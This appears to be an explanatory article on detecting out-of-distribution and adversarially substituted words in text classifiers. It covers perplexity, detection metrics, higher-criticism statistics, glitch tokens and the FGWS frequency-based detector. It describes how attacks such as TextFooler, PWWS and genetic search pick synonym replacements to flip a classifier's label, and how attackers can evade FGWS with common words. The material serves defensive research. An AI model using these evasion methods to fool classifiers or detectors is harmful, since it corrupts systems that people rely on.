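# Detecting out-of-distribution word replacements in language models

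## Inputs a language model was not trained for, and how they are flagged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. Take a classifier that learned from thousands of film reviews to label a review positive or negative, and three sentences that someone might send it:

- The film was hilarious from start to finish.
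- The film was uproarious from start to finish.
- Simmer the onions until they soften, then pour in the stock.

The "hilarious" sentence is typical of the classifier's training data. Replacing "hilarious" with "uproarious", a rarer synonym, is a *word-level perturbation*, a change to one or a few words of a text. The line about onions, which comes from a cooking site, is an example of a *sentence-level shift*, where a whole sentence or document differs from the training data in source, topic, style or task.

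A classifier with only two labels will assign one of them even to an input unlike anything it was trained on, and its confidence may still be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Models that generate text fail in other ways. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summariser trained on BBC articles, for which a common failure on CNN articles was the output "All images are copyrighted".

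If a detector catches such an input first, the system can decline to answer, pass the text to a person, or discard it. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) recommend discarding the text when a company mines reviews to learn what its customers think, because an altered review reflects whoever altered it rather than a customer's opinion, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

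### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are often split into several. For each token, the model computes a *contextual embedding*, a vector that depends on the token and the surrounding text, so "funny" gets different vectors in "a funny film" and "a funny smell". Much of this research tests BERT, a language model from Google. A classifier built on BERT uses these vectors to compute a probability for each label. Researchers who study attacks call the model that a detector protects the *victim classifier*.

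Some language models also predict text from left to right, and their predictions give a direct measure of how odd a word is. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it in its context:

surprisal(x_t) = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal per token in a text. Suppose a model assigns "hilarious" a probability of 0.02 after "The film was" and assigns "uproarious" a probability of 0.0001. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 3.9 and 9.2. If each word is one token and the sentence's other seven words average a surprisal of 2.0 in both versions, replacing "hilarious" with "uproarious" raises the perplexity from about 9.4 to about 18.

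Comparing scores across papers requires checking whether a high value means an ordinary or an unusual text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives its perplexity formula without the minus sign, which makes it one divided by the usual perplexity, so a high value means an ordinary text. The paper also tests the plain probability of the whole text as a score and reports that it is highly sensitive to length. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number that is at most one.

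### From a text to a yes or no

Hofmann and colleagues define a text x as out of distribution if p(x) < ε, where p is the distribution that produced the training data and ε is a density threshold. A text above the threshold is *in-distribution*. Nobody knows p for real language, so a detector computes a single number for each text as a stand-in for p(x) and compares it with a cut-off. The number doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks texts roughly from ordinary to strange. The simplest stand-in, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability a classifier gives its top label. A lower probability makes the input more suspect.

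A common rule sets the cut-off so that 95% of a fresh batch of normal texts pass, which means the detector will wrongly flag about one normal text in twenty.

Experimenters can't measure p(x) either, so they usually count a text as OOD because of where it came from, which doesn't quite match the definition. "It was wonderful", taken from a cooking site, would count as OOD even though film reviewers write it all the time. Word-level perturbations raise the same problem, because a real reviewer could have written the replacement word, such as "uproarious". In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) handle this by treating perturbed texts as draws from a shifted distribution around the original one. This approach covers both altered texts and texts from other sources, but they don't specify how far a text must shift to count as OOD.

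### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 normal texts (N) and 5 abnormal ones (A) for abnormality. Ranked from most to least abnormal, they come out as

A A N A N A N N N N A

followed by the other fourteen N. All the usual measures can be read off this one ranking.

| Measure | How to get it from the ranking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Pair every A with every N (100 pairs) and count the pairs where A scores higher | 91% |
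| AUPRC, abnormal texts as positives | Read from the top; at each A, note what share of the texts so far are A; average | 77% |
| AUPRC, normal texts as positives | Read from the bottom and do the same for N | 98% |
| TPR10 | Flag 2 of the 20 N; count the A above the cut | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| FPR95 | Let 19 of the 20 N pass; count the A that pass with them | 2 of 5, or 40% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random abnormal text gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Random scoring gives 50%. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the positive class, the class being detected) against recall (the share of positive-class texts that the detector flags). Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but AUPRC changes because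 its chance level depends on how common the positive class is. Here the chance level is 20% with abnormal texts as positives and 80% with normal ones, so the 77% is a much better result than it looks beside the 98%.

Research communities differ in which texts they count as positive. Papers on OOD detection often count the normal texts. FPR95 is then the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted as normal when 95% of normal texts are accepted, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it in this sense for images. Researchers who work on adversarial text, including Yoo and colleagues and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *RTD-Guard*, count the perturbed texts as positives. Their TPR10 is the share of perturbed texts detected when 10% of clean texts are wrongly flagged. A "false positive" is therefore a missed anomaly under the first convention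 and a false alarm under the second. Arora and colleagues work on OOD detection but treat OOD texts as positives, and report the share of normal texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the ranking above, that means catching all five A, which also flags 6 of the 20 normal texts, or 30%, where FPR95 gave 40%.

Yoo and colleagues' definition of the true positive rate describes precision, but their results show that they computed recall. One of their detectors has a true positive rate of 48.7% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 61.4%. With about as many perturbed texts as clean ones and a 10% false-alarm rate, these figures are consistent only if the 48.7% is recall.

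A 10% false-alarm rate is also high. If one incoming review in a thousand is perturbed and the detector catches 80% of those, it will raise about 125 false alarms for each one it catches.

### Where unusual words come from

Unaltered text often contains rare words. A reviewer may write "uproarious" simply because they like the word. When Zhu and colleagues had a model pick out the least natural tokens in unaltered sentences, it typically picked proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words. Typing errors also produce unusual words, though some attackers imitate them. Li and colleagues give the example of "plcae" for "place", which people read without trouble but which can still change a model's answer.

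Random replacement changes words regardless of how much they matter to the classifier. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) used it as a baseline for their targeted attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. They replaced random words in film reviews with synonyms until the classifier's label changed. This lowered accuracy from 86.55% to 45.36%, with 22% of the words replaced. The targeted attack lowered it to 5.50% while replacing under 4% of the words.

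That targeted kind is *adversarial substitution*, where a search picks replacements to change the classifier's answer while keeping the meaning. Yoo and colleagues formally define it as a case where the classifier labels the original text correctly and the altered text differently, and the two texts pass a set of tests for being indistinguishable, for instance in meaning. One of the film reviews that Ren and colleagues print as a success flips from negative to positive when "hilarious" becomes "uproarious". But the review calls its film the "definitive documentary" on its subject and reads as praise, so the classifier's first answer looks like the mistake. The definition also depends heavily on the tests. In another of the reviews, changing "funny" to "laughable" flips the label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new label.

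Four attacks turn up again and again in the research on detection:

- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, finds the words whose deletion most lowers the classifier's confidence and replaces them with near-synonyms of the same part of speech. Against BERT it changed 6% of the words in long film reviews and 22% in short news items.
- PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and also swaps names for other names of the same type. It starts where the original word matters most and the swap does most damage.
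- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan's *BAE* (2020), gets its replacements from a language model that fills in a blanked-out word, so they suit the surrounding words.
- TF-adj is TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and a grammar checker, from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

Stricter limits on word replacements make attacks succeed much less often. Morris and colleagues asked human judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the judges were on average "Not sure". They agreed that the meaning was preserved by TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits, but its success rate was at least 71 percentage points lower on every dataset. Yoo and colleagues tested attacks on a BERT classifier with film reviews and found that TextFooler succeeded in 99% of attempts, PWWS in 97%, BAE in 64% and TF-adj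 in 11%.

An attacker also has reason to avoid odd words. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* lists non-suspicion among the requirements for a realistic attack, alongside preserved meaning, correct grammar and overlap with the original text. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives an example that fails the non-suspicion requirement, a synonym from Shakespeare's English in a modern academic paper. Attacks that draw on lists of synonyms can produce such replacements because the lists include words regardless of whether anyone still uses them.

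Adversarial text is not always improbable. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate clean from perturbed texts by their perplexity under GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Against the BAE and TF-adj attacks, the AUROC was between 62.7% and 68.5% on three datasets, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A classifier can also label improbable text correctly. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on short sentences from film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. This is a *background shift*: the subject changes, but the language of praise and blame stays much the same. Perplexity distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 98.7%, but the classifier still labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film sentences.

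## How one replaced word differs from a whole text out of distribution

A language model computes the log-probability of a text as a sum with one term per token:

log p(x) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

Each term is minus the surprisal of one token. In "The film was uproarious from start to finish", the invented surprisals from earlier (9.2 for "uproarious" and an average of 2.0 for the other seven words) add up to 23.2. With "hilarious" the total is 17.9, so the replacement adds 5.3, all from one word. A different eight-word sentence could also reach 23.2 if its words were on average 0.66 more surprising than those of the "hilarious" sentence. Both sentences would have a perplexity of about 18, so perplexity would not distinguish the one with a single strange word from the one that is slightly strange throughout.

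One replaced word affects the perplexity less as the text gets longer. In a 200-token review, the same replacement raises the average surprisal by 5.3/200, or 0.027, and the perplexity by less than 3%. If the surprisal of every token rises by 0.66, however, the perplexity nearly doubles at any length.

For a model that reads from left to right, it's easy to write down which terms a replacement can change. Call the surprisals s_t before the replacement and s′_t after it, and suppose the replaced word is a single token at position k. The total changes by

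(s′_k − s_k) + Σ over t > k of (s′_t − s_t)

Terms before position k stay the same, because the model computed them before it reached the replacement. The term at k rises sharply if the new word is rare. Later terms change only because their context has changed, usually slightly and in either direction.

When the whole text comes from another source, any term can change. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use a result from information theory that gives the average size of the effect. Under certain regularity conditions, the average surprisal of a long text from a source Q, measured with a model M, approaches

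H(Q) + D(Q‖M)

H(Q) is the source's entropy rate, the surprisal per token under a perfect model of Q. D(Q‖M) is the extra surprisal per token from using M instead, so the total extra surprisal grows with the length of the text. Words such as "the" probably contribute little of it and topic words more, so "every term rises slightly" is a simplification.

The formula also shows that this can fail when recipes are more predictable than film reviews. Their lower H can cancel their higher D, so that a model of film reviews assigns them no higher surprisal than the reviews. Repetition has a similar effect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that repeating a phrase five times made altered texts look more ordinary than unaltered ones.

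### A worked example

In an idealised example, each of 100 tokens has a strangeness score, and the scores in clean text are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A replaced word adds 5 to one score, while a sentence-level shift adds 0.3 to all of them. The detector takes either the mean or the maximum of the 100 scores and uses a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean texts.

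The mean of 100 such scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. A standard normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645, so the cut-off for the mean is 1.645 × 0.1 = 0.1645.

- One token raised by 5 lifts the mean by 0.05. The detector catches it with probability P(Z > (0.1645 − 0.05)/0.1) = P(Z > 1.145), about 13%.
- All tokens raised by 0.3 lift the mean by 0.3. The probability is P(Z > (0.1645 − 0.3)/0.1) = P(Z > −1.355), about 91%.

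For the maximum, the cut-off c must be set so that all 100 clean scores stay below it with probability 0.95. If Φ(c) is the probability that one clean score stays below c, then Φ(c)^100 = 0.95, so c ≈ 3.28.

- With one token raised by 5, the detector misses only if that token stays below 3.28 and so do the other 99. The probability of a miss is Φ(3.28 − 5) × Φ(3.28)^99 ≈ 0.043 × 0.95 ≈ 0.04, so the detector catches about 96%.
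- With all tokens raised by 0.3, the probability of a miss is Φ(3.28 − 0.3)^100 ≈ 0.87, so it catches about 13%.

The same steps work for other lengths:

| Tokens in the text | One raised by 5: mean | One raised by 5: maximum | All raised by 0.3: mean | All raised by 0.3: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 98% | 44% | 12% |
| 100 | 13% | 96% | 91% | 13% |
| 400 | 8% | 92% | nearly 100% | 15% |

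As a text gets longer, the mean token score becomes better for detecting a shift across the whole text but worse for detecting a single replaced word. The maximum token score also becomes slightly worse for detecting one word, because a longer text has more clean tokens that could score high by chance, so the cut-off has to be higher.

The maximum still depends on the word being strange. If a replacement raises the word's score by only 2 in a text of 100 tokens, the maximum catches 14% of replacements and the mean catches 7%. An attacker who picks words that suit their context can therefore evade both.

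### Between one word and all of them

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to text. They call a signal *sparse* if it affects a few of many measurements and *dense* if it affects a large share. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare the sum of squared scores with the largest score when only one of p scores is raised. The sum of squares needs a rise of at least the order of p^(1/4), while the maximum needs only about √(2 log p). The plain mean does worse than either. Its random variation is 1/√p and one token moves it by only a p-th of the rise, so the rise has to be of order √p. For 10,000 tokens the three values are 10, 4.3 and 100. For 100 tokens they are 3.2, 3.0 and 10, so on a short text the sum of squares does nearly as well as the maximum. (These are growth rates, and a real cut-off would include constants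 that they leave out.)

Attacks on classifiers usually replace several words, which puts them between the two extremes. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse such cases by supposing that a fraction n^(−β) of n scores is raised by √(2r log n). A larger β means fewer raised scores, and a larger r means stranger ones. As n grows, detection becomes possible when r is above a boundary:

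- r > β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

A test based on the maximum score needs the second condition for every β. It is therefore as good as any method when β is at least 3/4, but when β is lower, the replaced words must be stranger than necessary for the test to detect them. When β is above 1/2 and each score rises by at most √(2 log n), too few scores rise to show up in a sum over all the tokens.

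In a text of n tokens, β = 3/4 means n^(1/4) raised tokens and β = 1/2 means √n, which for 100 tokens is about 3 and exactly 10. At that length, the maximum suits up to about three replaced words and a sum suits more than ten, with a gap in between. TextFooler changed 6% of the words in long film reviews. At that rate it would replace 12 words in a 200-word review, which falls in the gap (roughly 4 to 14 words at that length). At the 22% it changed in short news items, it would replace about 9 words out of 40, enough for a sum to be the better choice. These estimates are rough because the theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity. Donoho and Jin's simulations used a million scores, and they left open whether the theory describes small samples.

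For the gap they propose *higher criticism*, an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds 11 of them significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels at once. It first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean token would score at least as high. Then, for each level α up to some limit, it computes

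HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

and keeps the largest result. Inserting average counts from the worked example shows why the level matters:

| Level α | HC(α), one token raised by 5 | HC(α), all raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

A single strange word stands out at a strict level, while a shift across the whole text stands out at a loose one. Taking the largest value over all levels removes the need to know in advance how many words an attacker replaced.

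This flexibility can cause false alarms, because the smallest p-value in a clean text is sometimes tiny by chance and makes HC very large. Donoho and Jin found that ignoring p-values below 1/n helps in samples of moderate size. In a 100-token text, though, this rules out every level below 0.01, and at 0.01 the single word from the example gives an HC of only about 1. The correction therefore helps with several mildly odd words but removes most of the evidence for one very odd word.

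Kashtan and Kipnis applied higher criticism to language-model scores of whole sentences. Their normal texts were articles written by a language model such as GPT-3.5, and the anomalies were a few human-written sentences. They measured each sentence's average surprisal under a smaller model, converted it to a p-value by comparing it with machine-written sentences of the same length, and combined the p-values. On Wikipedia-style articles, higher criticism was more accurate at every setting than taking the smallest p-value. It also outperformed a classifier trained on vectors for whole articles.

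They also asked a person to edit 18 machine-written biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. The higher-criticism score rose in all 18. With Microsoft's Phi-2 as the scoring model, 12 of the edited biographies were significant at the 5% level, but so were 3 of the unedited ones. With GPT-2, 6 of the edited biographies and none of the unedited ones were significant.

That is decent support for the statistics, but it doesn't carry over directly to single words. Kashtan and Kipnis found surprisal ineffective for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer and excluded them. Averaging over a sentence smooths out variation between individual tokens, but a word-level detector has to work with that variation.

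### What a rare word does inside a model

In the worked example, the replaced word is one token with one high score, but a replaced word is often split into several tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of splitting text into tokens, byte-pair encoding. It starts from the smallest units of a text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, following rules learned from a training corpus. Few of those rules fit a rare word, so it tends to stay in pieces. In one recent model, "Infrastructure" is a single token, but deleting one merge rule breaks it into three. BERT's tokeniser works on a similar principle.

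Splitting a word into several tokens changes its scores even if the model assigns the whole word the same probability. Suppose "uproarious" becomes three tokens with surprisals of 5.5, 3.0 and 0.7. They still add up to 9.2, but the highest token score is now 5.5. The sentence also has ten tokens instead of eight, which lowers its average surprisal to 2.32 and its perplexity to about 10, close to the 9.4 of the "hilarious" version. Adding up the surprisals within each word before taking the maximum keeps the word's score at 9.2. The effect of splitting is one reason to check whether a detector scores words or tokens.

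Rarity also affects the vector a model starts from. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector, which the model looks up before it processes any context. If an entry is rare in the training data, the model has few chances to learn a good vector for it. The extreme cases are *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that cause erratic output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to entries occurring too rarely in the training data to form stable vectors.

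In 2024, Land and Bartolo introduced a way to find under-trained tokens by comparing each token's vector with those of tokens that never appeared in training. *MUTANT* (2025) applies this idea by adding dummy tokens to a vocabulary, averaging their vectors after training and finding the real tokens nearest that average. It also compares two tokenisers that share 90% of their vocabulary. The one that filled the last 10% with multi-word expressions produced far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding pieces of words.

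The problem persists in 2026. Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of entries failed at least one test. Counting characters is a hard test of whether a model has learned a token, but only 15% to 29% of the failing entries failed that test alone. The rest failed repetition, spelling or both. Undertrained vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two Llama 3.1 models with vocabularies of the same size, 128,256 entries, failed on different numbers of them, 22,026 for the smaller model and 15,878 for the larger.

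Glitch tokens are less informative about a word like "uproarious" than they might seem. A glitch token is a string with its own undertrained entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "fortawesome", which led one model to describe a game about building forts instead of an icon library. A rare synonym more often has no entry and reaches the model as several pieces, each of which may be common elsewhere. Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of glitch tokens by splitting them, replacing each with a well-chosen sequence of other tokens that spell the same string. The choice of pieces matters, because simply undoing the last merge fixed only 38% to 44% on the three models where they tried it.

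A strange token can also change its neighbours' vectors, because language models compute each contextual embedding through *attention*, which mixes in information from other tokens. In BERT this can affect tokens on both sides of the word, but in a left-to-right model it affects only those after it. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that glitch tokens shift both attention patterns and activity in a model's middle layers. When Tang and colleagues repaired a glitch token, the surprisal of the following 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average. This effect is small, and an ordinary rare word presumably has an even smaller one.

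The mean detects more replacements when their effect spreads like this. If the replaced word in the worked example also raised each of the next ten scores by 0.5, the total rise would double from 5 to 10 and the mean would detect 26% instead of 13%, which is still far less than the maximum detects.

### Clean text has peaks too

The maximum did well in the worked example largely because clean scores almost never exceeded 3.28. Real text contains technical terms, quotations and names, and Zhu and colleagues found that names can look unnatural to a model.

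Suppose one clean text in five contains a name whose score is raised by 5, like that of a replaced word. To keep false alarms at 5%, the cut-off for the maximum must rise from 3.28 to about 5.67. If names are equally common in the altered texts, the maximum now catches 29% of the replacements, down from 96%, while the mean catches 12%, down from 13%. Names therefore remove most of the maximum's advantage. A better way of combining scores can't restore it, because names and replacements raise the score by the same amount, so the detector needs a different score that separates them.

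Clean scores depart from the idealisation in less damaging ways as well:

- *Shape.* Surprisal is never negative and has no upper limit, so it can't be normally distributed. The theory tolerates this fairly well. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that higher criticism stays optimal for a broad class of distributions, given mild regularity conditions.
- *Dependence.* Neighbouring tokens influence each other's scores. Kashtan and Kipnis note that short-range dependence has little effect on the cut-off for higher criticism, while other kinds can reduce its power.
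- *Position.* Tokens early in a sentence are harder to predict than later ones. A word with a surprisal of 8 may be unremarkable at the start of a sentence and strange at the end.

The mean can also miss an OOD text even when every token is abnormal. Hofmann and colleagues construct a toy case with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No OOD token is close to a normal one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). Averaging detects a dense shift only if the tokens move in roughly the same direction. Attention pooling is one attempt to avoid this limitation.

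### Semantic and background features

Counting how many tokens changed leaves out whether the change matters to the classifier's task. For that, Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into two groups. *Semantic features* are those that help determine the label, such as words of praise in a review. *Background features*, such as whether the review discusses a film or a book, don't depend on the label. Writing φ(x) for the features of a text x and y for its label:

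φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) p(φ_b(x))

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)) for every label y

p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x))

A *semantic shift* changes the distribution of φ_s, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the distribution of φ_b, as in the earlier move from film reviews to Yelp reviews.

The division predicts which detectors should notice what. A language model estimates p(x), which contains both factors, so either kind of shift can lower it. A classifier estimates the probability of a label, and by Bayes' rule

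p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b(x) | y) p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y)

The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about a background shift.

This derivation splits p(x | y) into two factors, which requires semantic and background features to be independent *within each label*. The four formulas don't provide this, and independence overall doesn't guarantee it. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so how it affects the label depends on the background. Arora and colleagues say they assume separate groups of features for simplicity.

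Single-word replacements are a hard test for the scheme. Here are four ways to replace "hilarious" in "The film was hilarious from start to finish":

| Replacement | Evidence for the label | How usual in film reviews | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| uproarious | same | rarer | background |
| hilarius (misspelt) | same | very rare | background |
| tedious | reversed | common | semantic |
| laughable | readers may disagree | fairly common | unclear |

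"Tedious" changes the semantic features of this one text without making it unusual. "The film was tedious from start to finish" is an ordinary negative review, so it isn't OOD if OOD is defined as low p(x). A semantic *shift* requires semantic features that are rare or absent in the training data, so changing the features of one text isn't enough. Arora and colleagues still count film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the label as a semantic shift, and perplexity separated them from the originals with an AUROC of only 53.5%. We would expect this if most of the edited reviews are ordinary reviews with the opposite label.

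Rare synonyms cause a different problem. The formulas describe the true distribution of texts and labels, under which "uproarious" is as good a sign of praise as "hilarious". A trained classifier only estimates that distribution, and it may have seen "uproarious" too rarely to learn which label it goes with. Adversarial attacks exploit this by looking for replacements that are background changes to human readers but affect the classifier like semantic changes. So the argument that a classifier's confidence is unaffected by background changes fails for the replacements that matter most, although the classifier may still be highly confident in the wrong label.

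Perplexity's success with background shifts also doesn't imply that it should catch rare synonyms. Arora and colleagues simulate a background shift by moving every background feature by the same amount, and replacing film reviews with Yelp reviews is a similarly dense change. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses the same division and also treats a background shift as a change of dataset, so whole texts differ. A rare synonym is a background change in one word. The closest case Arora and colleagues tested was a spelling error in one word of a sentence pair, where perplexity had an AUROC of 43.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

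## Scoring words by rarity and by language-model surprise

Replacement words are often rarer than the originals, so the simplest detectors count how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data and treat infrequent ones as suspect. Other detectors use a language model's surprisal, which also rises when a common word appears where it doesn't fit.

### How much rarer the replacements are

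In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured the difference on two sets of film reviews, IMDb (full-length reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences). The classifier under attack was RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. For every replacement, they compared the natural logarithms of the two words' counts in the training data, so a difference of 1 means the new word is about 2.7 times rarer.

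The experiments also covered two attacks besides random replacement and PWWS. The "prioritised" attack chooses words at random but keeps whichever synonym most lowers the classifier's confidence. The "genetic" attack evolves a population of altered texts over many rounds and takes its replacements from words with similar vectors.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean log count, original word | Mean log count, replacement | Roughly how many times rarer | Effect size | Effect size without unseen words |
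|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

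The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means in units of standard deviation. A value of 0.8 counts as large. The effect sizes were between 1.0 and 2.0 against two older kinds of neural network.

The gap is widest for random replacement, which doesn't search for damaging words, so the gap seems to come mainly from the synonym lists. Most words in a text are common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is. A writer who used a thesaurus with no intent to fool a model would presumably produce the same gap.

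On SST-2, much of the gap comes from words that never occur in the training data. Leaving them out cuts the effect size for PWWS from 0.9 to 0.4. Assuming these words were included in the averages with a log count of zero, they made up about a quarter of PWWS's replacements on SST-2 and an eighth on IMDb.

### Frequency-guided word substitutions

A detector can't measure this gap directly, because it receives the altered text without the original. Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), the detector that Mozes and colleagues built, guesses at the original instead. Write φ(w) for the log count of a word w in the training data and f(X)_y for the probability the classifier gives label y on text X. The steps are:

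1. Classify the text X and note the predicted label y.
2. Select every word with φ(w) below a threshold δ.
3. For each selected word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of vectors that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. The number of neighbours was 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2.
4. Replace the selected word with the most frequent candidate, provided that it is more frequent than the word itself. Call the resulting text X′.
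5. Flag the text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

The classifier labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes the text to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labels negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS selects "impertinent" and "odoriferous" as rare and replaces them with their most frequent candidates, which in this case are the original words, "smart" and "sweet". The probability of "negative" then falls to 0.1%. The score is 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562, so FGWS flags the text for any γ below 0.562.

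FGWS doesn't need to recover the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative. The probability of "positive" fell from 0.887 to 0.087, which gives a score of 0.80.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by attacking a validation set with the prioritised attack and seeing which threshold worked best. They set γ so that at most 10% of clean validation texts would raise a false alarm. On the test sets, the false-alarm rates were 9.3% for IMDb and 11.4% for SST-2, and FGWS caught these shares of the successful attacks:

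| Attack | IMDb: share caught | IMDb: F1 | SST-2: share caught | SST-2: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5% | 86.6% | 61.3% | 71.0% |
| Prioritised | 92.0% | 91.4% | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Genetic | 81.5% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 67.7% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 82.3% | 65.6% | 74.2% |

FGWS did best against the prioritised attack, which was used to tune it, so the other rows better indicate how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack. FGWS had a higher F1 score than DISP, which uses a trained model to spot replaced tokens, in six of the eight comparisons and an equal score in one.

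The frequency rule also does better than replacing only unknown words. On IMDb, with a convolutional network as the victim, FGWS had an F1 of 83.9% against PWWS, compared with 45.4% for a baseline that swapped every word missing from the training data for a random related one. On SST-2, though, the baseline did slightly better than FGWS against random replacement, where unseen words are most common.

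Under stricter false-alarm limits of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit.

### Common replacements

The threshold δ identifies words that are rare overall, but the evidence behind FGWS concerns words that are rarer than the ones they replaced. A replacement can be much rarer than the original word and still be too common to fall below δ. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings" and flipped the label to positive. The log counts are 8.03 for "old" and 5.06 for "ancient", so "ancient" is about 20 times rarer, but it still occurs about 160 times in the training data. FGWS treated it as an ordinary word, changed nothing in the review and missed the attack.

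PWWS sometimes even picks a word that is more common than the original, but a frequency detector can still catch the attack through its other replacements. In one review, PWWS replaced "check" (6.19) with "stop" (6.54), giving "I decided to stop it out". FGWS left "stop" alone but flagged the review because of other replacements, including "undecomposed" for "good".

When FGWS misses the replaced words, it can also push the classifier further towards the wrong label. In a sentence about "special anime magic", PWWS changed "magic" to "deception" and "hard to resist" to "laborious to hold". FGWS left all three replacements in place and changed "unmistakable", which PWWS had not altered, to "subtle". The classifier's confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

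An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for such cases. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) tested attacks that could query both the detector and a news classifier, and found FGWS ineffective against them. It suggests this is because attackers can keep to high-frequency words. But when Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements about as frequent as the original words, the attacks had fewer candidates and succeeded much less often. They did not determine how well FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

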